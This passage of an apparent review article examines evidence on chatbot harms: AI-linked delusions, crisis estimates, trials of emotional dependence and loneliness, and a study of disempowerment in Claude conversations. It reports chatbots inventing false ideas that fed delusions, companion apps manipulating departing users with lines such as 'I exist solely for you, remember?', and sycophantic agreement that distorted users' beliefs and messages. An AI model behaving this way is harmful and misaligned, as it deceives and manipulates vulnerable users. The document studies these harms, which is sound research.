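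Illness could also cause the heavy use. A person entering a manic episode may sleep little, write thousands of messages, and would probably find grand theories in whatever they were reading. Moore and colleagues had no medical records, but in 15 of the logs the user wrote at least five messages that the LLM marked as reporting a mental disorder. This is weak evidence of earlier psychosis, because the code includes self-diagnosis and conditions such as ADHD, and people confirmed only 6 of the 10 matches they checked. The Human Line Project, a support group, has reported that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. That figure is not based on clinical examinations, and members with no such history could still have been having a first episode of psychosis.

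Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reported in 2025 that he had treated 12 people with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use, mostly young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. Other UCSF doctors described a woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Case reports like these can establish the order of events better than chat logs can, but they also lack a comparison group.

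The best evidence that chatbots contributed to the delusions is that some of the false ideas in the logs came from the chatbot, including the erroneous physics and the claim that someone was in danger. An illness might explain why a person was ready to believe these ideas, but not why the chatbot wrote them. It is therefore reasonable to think that chatbots made some of these episodes worse or longer. It is still unknown whether they caused delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and the 19 logs cannot settle that question.

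### The term "AI psychosis"

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He returned to the idea in August 2025, after receiving many emails from users, relatives and journalists. He thought he had very likely been right, but most of the accounts were anecdotal, and he called for systematic research.

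His hypothesis is narrower than the phrase "AI psychosis", which spread through the press in mid-2025 and is not a recognised diagnosis. Several psychiatrists object to the phrase because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking, whereas most reports about chatbots describe only delusions. The phrase also implies that AI is the cause, which no one has established.

Some psychologists and communication researchers would go further and drop the medical words. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. In their poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, they put question marks after "delusion" and "psychosis" and asked for something clearer than "a colloquial label for a heterogeneous set of experiences". They attribute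 the experiences to a mix of individual vulnerability, the model's behaviour and other factors.

The choice of words affects who gets counted. A definition based on the clinical criteria for a psychotic disorder could exclude someone who spends three weeks on a worthless theory and then recovers, even if that person lost a job or a marriage. A looser definition would include people with odd but harmless beliefs. Moore and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding fiction, common religions and astrology from their code for delusional thinking. They warn that their codes describe these conversations and cannot diagnose anyone.

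### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and every 100 million weekly users would include about 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in the second.

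These are estimates of how many people in difficulty use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic episodes without using a chatbot, and some who do use one may be looking for help.

Rare conditions are also hard to count with software. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of an emergency, and that a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 people by mistake, more than the 700 it flags correctly. A real detector would also miss people who use euphemisms. OpenAI can correct for such errors if it measures them well, but outsiders cannot check the result without access to the conversations. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities.

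OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT responds. The New York Times report, which the MIT Media Lab reposted, describes a proposal by safety researchers to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions. The proposal lapsed for months, until the company received reports of severe cases. The Media Lab later found that a newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. OpenAI has since tested short summaries that give the chatbot safety-related context, and reports that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates, because an improvement of 39% could mean a rise from 50% to 70% safe responses, or from 20% to 28%.

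### Human review

Brooks wanted a person to read his conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described human review for users who appear to be planning to harm others. Software sends their conversations to a small trained team, which can ban accounts. According to the post, ChatGPT instead directs suicidal users to a crisis line or other professional help.

OpenAI's review team appears to be far too small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Reviewing a chat afterward can still lead to a ban or reveal a fault in the model, but it may be too late to help the person in the conversation.

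Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts to improve its models, and that some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information. A user whose prompts they read loses some privacy without necessarily gaining any protection.

Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join the chat. Many of their participants went through repeated crises while using a chatbot, so a phone number may not be enough. The obstacle is the number of people to review, which would be 150,000 a week for every 100 million weekly users at OpenAI's estimated rate for suicidal planning. A responder who spent less than five minutes on each person could review 100 in an eight-hour day and 500 in a five-day week, so the service would need 300 responders even if the software made no false alarms.

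## The four-week ChatGPT trial and later tests of emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how daily chatbot use affects people in general, which the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm cannot show. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people recruited online to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the results for 981 of them.

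The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation topic. The three versions were text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. One group received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Another received a non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics. Combining the versions and topic types gave nine groups of about 109 people each.

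Questionnaires measured loneliness (the feeling of being isolated), socialising (actual contact with family and friends), emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it), and problematic use (compulsive use that damages health or social life).

The table gives the average score at the start and the differences at the end, adjusted for starting score, age, gender and daily minutes of use. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

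| Outcome (scale) | Starting average | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | 3.23 | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

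The differences between versions and topics are tiny, at most about a tenth of a point. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly (by 0.02) across all groups. Every group used a chatbot, so these falls could have come from the holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the trial randomised

The researchers randomised the version and the topic but not the amount of use. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it is only a correlation, and people having a bad month may have chatted more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not rule this out, because someone could lose a job or a partner during the trial.

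Differences in usage time also complicate the comparison between voice and text. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The analysis compares people who chatted for the same length of time, but six minutes a day was unusually long for text and ordinary for the engaging voice. Matching on time therefore compares unusually keen text users with average voice users, which could make voice look safer than it is. It also leaves out any harm that a voice causes by keeping people talking longer.

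Two other features of the trial could hide effects. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 39% entered the final analysis, and the researchers excluded people who used the chatbot too little. They also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so any rise during that week is part of the starting score.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, later found a larger effect in the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose a person. Among people given personal prompts, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those given non-personal prompts, the share choosing an AI barely changed (20.2% to 19.0%). Confiding in a chatbot seems to make people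 more willing to do it again. However, the share choosing an AI already differed by 11 points between the groups at the start, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of about 330. Uneven dropout might explain it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, but the groups may have differed in other ways too.

### Heavy users in ChatGPT's logs

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, looked at how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. Software searched more than 3 million conversations, so that nobody had to read them, for emotional signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. The study focused on heavy users, defined as people who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of Advanced Voice Mode messages on at least one day.

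Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth, about 600 people, showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. These results show how concentrated emotional use is. They cannot be used to estimate the share of all users who show these signs, because the group was selected from the most active voice users of a product that then had over 400 million users a week.

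The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Over three months, emotional signs stayed level or declined in most heavy users but increased steadily in a small number of people. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

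The trial showed a similar pattern among its heaviest users. The top tenth by usage, about 98 people, socialised less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The most common condition among them was the engaging voice with no set topic, which suggests that a product's design can affect who becomes a heavy user.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found the same association. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the follow-up survey, people who were using chatbots more intensively or more personally spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so this association cannot show which came first. Chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict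 wellbeing a year later.

### Replika against word games

A trial needs a group without a chatbot to show whether chatting is better or worse than doing something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. Replika users wanted company and support more than the players did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

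Four weeks later, 62% of the players who answered a follow-up survey were still playing, while 22% of the Replika users were still chatting. More vulnerable Replika users (those with poorer mental health, more loneliness or lower self-esteem) did not report a greater effect on their relationships than the others did.

These results are reassuring about large average effects, but a trial this small could easily miss modest ones. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the smallest difference that it would detect 80% of the time is about

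2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations.

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. On the loneliness scale Fang and colleagues used, 0.45 standard deviations would be about a third of a point, several times larger than any effect they found. The comparison within the Replika group was even weaker because only 31 people counted as vulnerable.

### Attachment and dependence

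Attachment is an emotional bond. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) lists four signs of it from psychology: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing confidence from them to do other things. He finds evidence of all four in users of companion chatbots, though it is weakest for the last. Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it impairs other parts of life. A person can be strongly attached to a dog without neglecting work or friends, and the same could be true of a chatbot.

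*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured attachment and dependence separately. For five weeks, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. Attachment rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. Dependence, measured by questions about excessive use, withdrawal and loss of control, did not rise significantly.

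The rise in attachment may partly reflect the study's instructions, because one of the five activities the researchers suggested was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The attachment question only asked people whether they felt attached, so some may have been reporting success at that activity. The result for dependence is limited by the small groups, which were about the same size as those in the Replika trial.

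Other studies mix dependence with attachment. Fang and colleagues' dependence scale includes distress at separation, which De Freitas counts as a sign of attachment. A higher score could therefore mean that someone misses the chatbot but is otherwise fine.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Research on addiction offers another way to tell a healthy bond from an unhealthy one. People usually want what they enjoy, but in addiction they can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

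The researchers found a direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, apparent emotion and personal disclosure. They added or subtracted this "steering vector" to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1). They randomly assigned which version each person used, whether they discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

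People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended grew faster with the warmer versions and averaged 6 points higher over the month. People who had used the warmer versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate warmth level of +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.3.

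They then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the paper treats as a signal of dependency. But about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if both trends were random and unrelated, so the figure is not good evidence that this many were becoming dependent. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

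The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues report it as a number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the increase in risk. The number was 23 for warmer versus colder versions, meaning that about 4 more people in every 100 showed the dependency pattern with the warmer versions. It was 11 for warmer versions combined with emotional topics, or about 9 more people in every 100.

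Warmth had no detectable average effect on people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way). Unlike the Replika trial, this one was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. However, this result applies only to the difference between warm and cold chatbots, and does not show how either compares with having no chatbot. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

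### Trials from 2026

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 people in the United States that varied whether a chatbot flattered its users. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used a neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. The flattering chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, which seemed to partly explain their lower satisfaction.

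People who have never used a chatbot are becoming harder to find, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied what happens when users stop. They assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom had used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the sites with a browser extension. The 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group and saw people in person more often. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Their general wellbeing did not change significantly.

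Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as recipes. A chatbot might therefore make people lonelier even if they form no emotional bond with it, by removing small reasons to talk to each other.

The evidence has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues found similar effects after adjusting for this difference in dropout. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

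The trial also indirectly tests whether heavier use makes people lonelier. If it did, heavy users should have benefited most from stopping. But the effect of stopping was unrelated to how long people said they used AI each day, although it was larger for those who had held an account longer. This weakens the case that minutes of use caused the loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial, but it doesn't rule out such an effect in extreme users.

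### Why the results differ

| Trial | What it compared | Length | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and different topics | 4 weeks | Very small differences |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference in social health |
| Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues | Daily emotional use or usual habits | 5 weeks | More attachment, no significant rise in dependence |
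| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder chatbot | 4 weeks | More attachment, same wellbeing |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Flattering or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Less satisfaction with social contact, same time with others |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 2 weeks | Less loneliness and more contact without AI |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different comparison groups, since a chatbot can be no worse than a word game but still worse than a friend. In one experiment that De Freitas reviews, a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

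The timing of measurement also matters. De Freitas describes a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after each chat, but the relief did not build up from day to day. A questionnaire given right after a conversation would record a benefit that one given at the end of the month might miss. Even five weeks may be too short for someone to drift away from their friends.

In most of these trials, the researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot, but in daily life people choose for themselves. Shi and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking people if they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigning them one or the other for a five-minute conversation. People rated the AI's support above the stranger's mainly when they had wanted to talk to an AI. A trial that gives Replika to every participant includes many people who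 would not have chosen it, and they may benefit less and face less risk than its regular users.

Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on a separate questionnaire about social health. Kirk and colleagues added a small test of behaviour. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did.

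Even a perfect measurement can mislead if researchers report only the average. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month. For 950 of them, loneliness falls by 0.05 points on the four-point scale, a change they would hardly notice. For the other 50, it rises by 0.8 points, which is about one standard deviation. The average change is

(950 × −0.05 + 50 × 0.8) / 1,000 = −0.0075.

The average user is very slightly less lonely, but one in 20 is much worse off. A group of 78, as in the Replika trial, would include about four such people. Researchers could look for them by comparing the share of people who got much worse in each randomised group, as Kirk and colleagues did with the dependency pattern. Counting such people in the chatbot group alone would not be enough, because some people get lonelier in any month.

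### When attachment helps and when it harms

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found that an app called Flourish helped students feel calmer and kept their positive feelings from declining as much as other students' did. The researchers counted everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the result does not reflect only enthusiastic users. The trial is evidence that a supportive app can help students, but not that emotional attachment to a chatbot is itself beneficial.

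Users often say the bond itself helps them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, most said that feeling understood and supported had improved their wellbeing, and some used the chatbot between therapy sessions. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the chatbot had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Such reports lack a comparison group, but it would be wrong to dismiss them, especially when they come from people who have nobody else to talk to.

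The same bond can harm a person when it replaces something they need. One man in the romance study stopped taking his medication and left therapy after his AI companion helped him manage stress. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Confiding in the chatbot may have both comforted this participant and reminded them of their isolation.

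Attachment also gives companies power over users. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, especially among those who had described the chatbot as a partner. An audit of five companion platforms, also reviewed by De Freitas, found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One chatbot told a departing user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In experiments with the general public, such messages kept people talking longer. A company could remove these messages without making its chatbot less comforting to someone who wants to talk.

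## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations and users' autonomy

A chatbot can change what someone believes, what they think is right, or what they do without affecting their mood or friendships. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma, who also led the 2023 study of how ratings encourage flattery, was then at Anthropic. The team found severe risks in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to approve of the risky conversations.

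### What counts as disempowerment

The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition does not depend on how much power a person has, so a deceived millionaire can be more disempowered than a prisoner who sees their position clearly and acts on their own values.

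The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot leads them to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, it has distorted their view of reality. If they know the forest matters ecologically but the chatbot presses them into putting economic needs first, it has distorted their value judgement. They may also know the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask the chatbot to write their comment to the planners because they are short of time. If the comment misstates their position, the chatbot has distorted their action, even though their beliefs and values are intact. The definition applies equally to both sides, so talking a supporter of the development into values that were not their own would be just as disempowering.

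Deference becomes disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's own values. It need not be disempowering when children follow their parents' guidance or adults choose to let others decide. Losing a skill is disempowering when the skill was part of how the person judged or acted for themselves. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars need not be disempowered, since they can use GPS. The person with the misleading comment has not lost a skill, because they could still have written a better one.

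Transcripts seldom reveal people's deeper values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. Doctors have this potential over patients because they control prescriptions and explain the illness. It becomes actual disempowerment if the doctor doesn't do what the patient would consider to be in their own interest. Sharma and colleagues counted disempowerment as actual only when the transcript contained a sign of it, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

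### How Claude rated the conversations

The conversations took place on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. The team analysed them with Clio, which uses language models to process conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little bearing on autonomy, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations.

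Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild reality distortion, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Software also grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group, with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

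Opus rated four "amplifying factors" too. These are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely:

- vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation
- emotional attachment to the chatbot
- reliance on it to get through daily life
- authority projection, which means treating it as a superior.

Conversations with more severe factors generally had more potential for distortion and more signs that it had happened. But the same model made all the ratings from the same text, so part of this link could come from how the model rates. For example, it may rate a conversation that sounds desperate as worse on every scale.

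To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus's ratings matched that person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Random guesses on a four-level scale would be within one level 50% to 75% of the time, so the 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

### How often the risk appeared

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
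|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The odds in the table are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, making it much more common than any severe distortion. Severe attachment appeared in one in 1,200, severe reliance in one in 2,500 and severe authority projection in one in 3,900.

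Small percentages add up on a large service. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the rate for Claude applies to it, the number with severe potential for reality distortion is

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 a day.

About 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user, though the two groups can overlap. These figures count conversations, and the team did not link conversations by the same user, so the study can't show whether the risk is spread across many people or falls repeatedly on a few. Other chatbots also behave differently and attract different users.

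As with OpenAI's counts of users in crisis, false alarms could badly distort the 0.076% figure. That figure is about 1,140 conversations, and a false-alarm rate of 1% among the 110,233 conversations that Opus read would alone have produced about 1,100. The check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule this out, because even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

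The method is known to have flagged some conversations wrongly and missed others. Among 539 conversations that Opus marked for authority projection, the second most common type was users making Claude address them as "Master", the reverse of what the team was looking for. In a separate test, the initial filter discarded about 12% of conversations with a moderate or severe distortion risk or amplifying factor. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

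The differences between subjects are large enough to be more trustworthy. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with roughly 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks Claude about their marriage.

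### The messages users regretted

Reality distortion most often occurred when Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and seldom involved invented facts. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Users tended to build on each confirmation, so the distortion usually grew over the conversation. Value judgement distortion changed less as the conversation went on. Users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. The partners could also be harmed, as affected non-users.

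Action distortion most often took the form of complete scripts. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and continued asking for 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, along with advice such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Users copied the text with few changes and came back for the next message.

One summary covers about 50 cases in which users sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many users regretted it immediately and felt that the words were not their own, saying things like "it wasn't me". Some recipients blocked or rejected them. A reviewer reading only the drafts might have found them tactful and well written, because the problem was how poorly they suited the sender.

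Regret is an imperfect sign of disempowerment. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially after a rejection, and someone may blame Claude for a relationship that was ending anyway. But a user who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. People who have come to believe something false are even less likely to report it, and in most of the study's cases of actual reality distortion, the user went on believing. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of real examples for checking the software that detected actual disempowerment. The study found no actual value distortion, but this is very weak evidence that none occurred, since a person whose values have shifted may not notice.

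### The rise in user-feedback data

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, the team looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

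Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause of the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase was spread over months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving feedback. Better models could also raise the share of risky conversations by failing less often. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 200 are complaints about failed tasks, cutting the complaints to 100 raises the risky share from 5% to 5.6%, although the number of risky conversations has not changed.

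The share of thumbs-up ratings climbed from 76% to 84% over the year, which fits a fall in complaints. But it barely changed between May and June 2025 (81.5% to 82.3%), so fewer complaints are unlikely to explain the sharpest part of the rise.

Evidence from individual users avoids some of these problems. Myra Cheng, who led the quarrel experiment, worked with another team to collect chat histories donated by users. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. They looked for requests that treat the chatbot as an oracle, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", rather than ask for help in thinking the question through. Among personal questions, the odds that the same person would ask in the oracle style rose by 40% a year. Someone who began by asking 50% of their personal questions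 this way would ask 58% this way a year later.

A trend seen in the same people over time cannot be caused by a change in who uses the product. But oracle requests did not grow as a share of all messages, partly because people asked chatbots to write fewer personal messages for them. The 52 donors also regularly used chatbots for personal matters, and another 87 people who qualified for the study did not complete it.

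### Approval and the preference model

Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of the rated conversations, and to a larger share of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise merely because people rate advice more favorably than code. However, the comparison is between different conversations, so it does not show how the same users would have rated a reply that returned the decision to them.

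Approval was below average where users appeared to have acted against their values. This result is partly due to the method, because the software used regret as one sign of such actions. Approval was above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A developer relying on thumbs ratings would therefore detect some of the regretted messages but miss the false beliefs.

Training on approval can make a model more sycophantic, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether it would also reward disempowering replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such replies and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model (also called a reward model) to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches.

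Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. As the batches grew, disempowering replies did not become much more or less common among the model's picks, so it neither favored them, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them. A chatbot trained on its scores would probably keep whatever tendency to disempower users it started with. The test was rough, because the model that judged the replies sometimes judged the same advice differently depending on whether it ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

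A developer who wants fewer such replies may have to train for that directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one attempt. In about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic 9% of the time, but 25% when the subject was relationships. It was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18% against 9%). Some of these users may be pressing Claude until it agrees, which complicates the earlier study's ratings, because they mostly count pushback as a sign that users are thinking for themselves.

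Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company cannot tell how much of this came from the new examples, because much else changed between the two models. Reducing sycophancy would not solve the whole problem, because a chatbot can disagree frankly with a user and still write the break-up message they ask for.

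### Is wanting to defer a harm?

In most of the risky conversations, users asked Claude what to do and it told them, without pushing them toward anything. The approval ratings could mean that people enjoy something bad for them or, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, that people have a robust desire to defer. Someone who finds writing painful may get a message from Claude that expresses their feelings better than they could alone.

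The study's definition allows for this, but its ratings do so only partly. They treat handing over moral judgements and decisions as a risk, however good the advice is. Under the rules for value judgements, a user who asks eight times which car to buy gets a mild rating even if Claude responds appropriately. The figures for value and action distortion are therefore a better measure of how much people delegate than of how often delegation goes wrong. This objection applies less to reality distortion, because that rating depends mainly on whether Claude endorsed something false or unknowable.

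One way to separate welcome deference from the harmful kind is to show people how they use chatbots and ask whether they want to use them that way. Cheng and colleagues gave each of 52 donors a report on their own chat history. Only 12 had correctly named their most common type of request beforehand. After seeing the report, 19 said they intended to use chatbots less as oracles. "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" one asked. But 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, while 23 thought they used it more than they would like. Asked how a chatbot should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned toward support and 6 leaned toward direction.

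The report's wording may have influenced their answers, since it gave oracle requests the unflattering label "Tell me what to think or do". The researchers also did not check whether anyone changed their habits. Still, the answers suggest that a person's wish to defer is, by itself, a poor guide to whether deferring is harmful. Some people endorse the habit when they see it and others do not, and many had not known how strong it was.

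Deferring to an AI on one decision also differs from a growing habit of deferring to it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains control over events as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before launch may find that no single answer can do much harm, but that finding can become outdated as the user comes to trust the system more.

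A chatbot's manner also affects how often people make oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the three-week trial of flattering chatbots, which had also tested a balanced version and one that challenged its users. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. Making a chatbot more argumentative may not, then, make people more independent.

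Anthropic also recommends teaching users to notice when they are handing over their judgement. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a reply to the study, matches an existing set of AI-literacy lessons to the study's categories. The lessons fit the three distortions better than they fit attachment or reliance, and the author warns that a match made after reading the study may be wishful. The matching also doesn't show whether such lessons change what people do.

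### Who can check the figures

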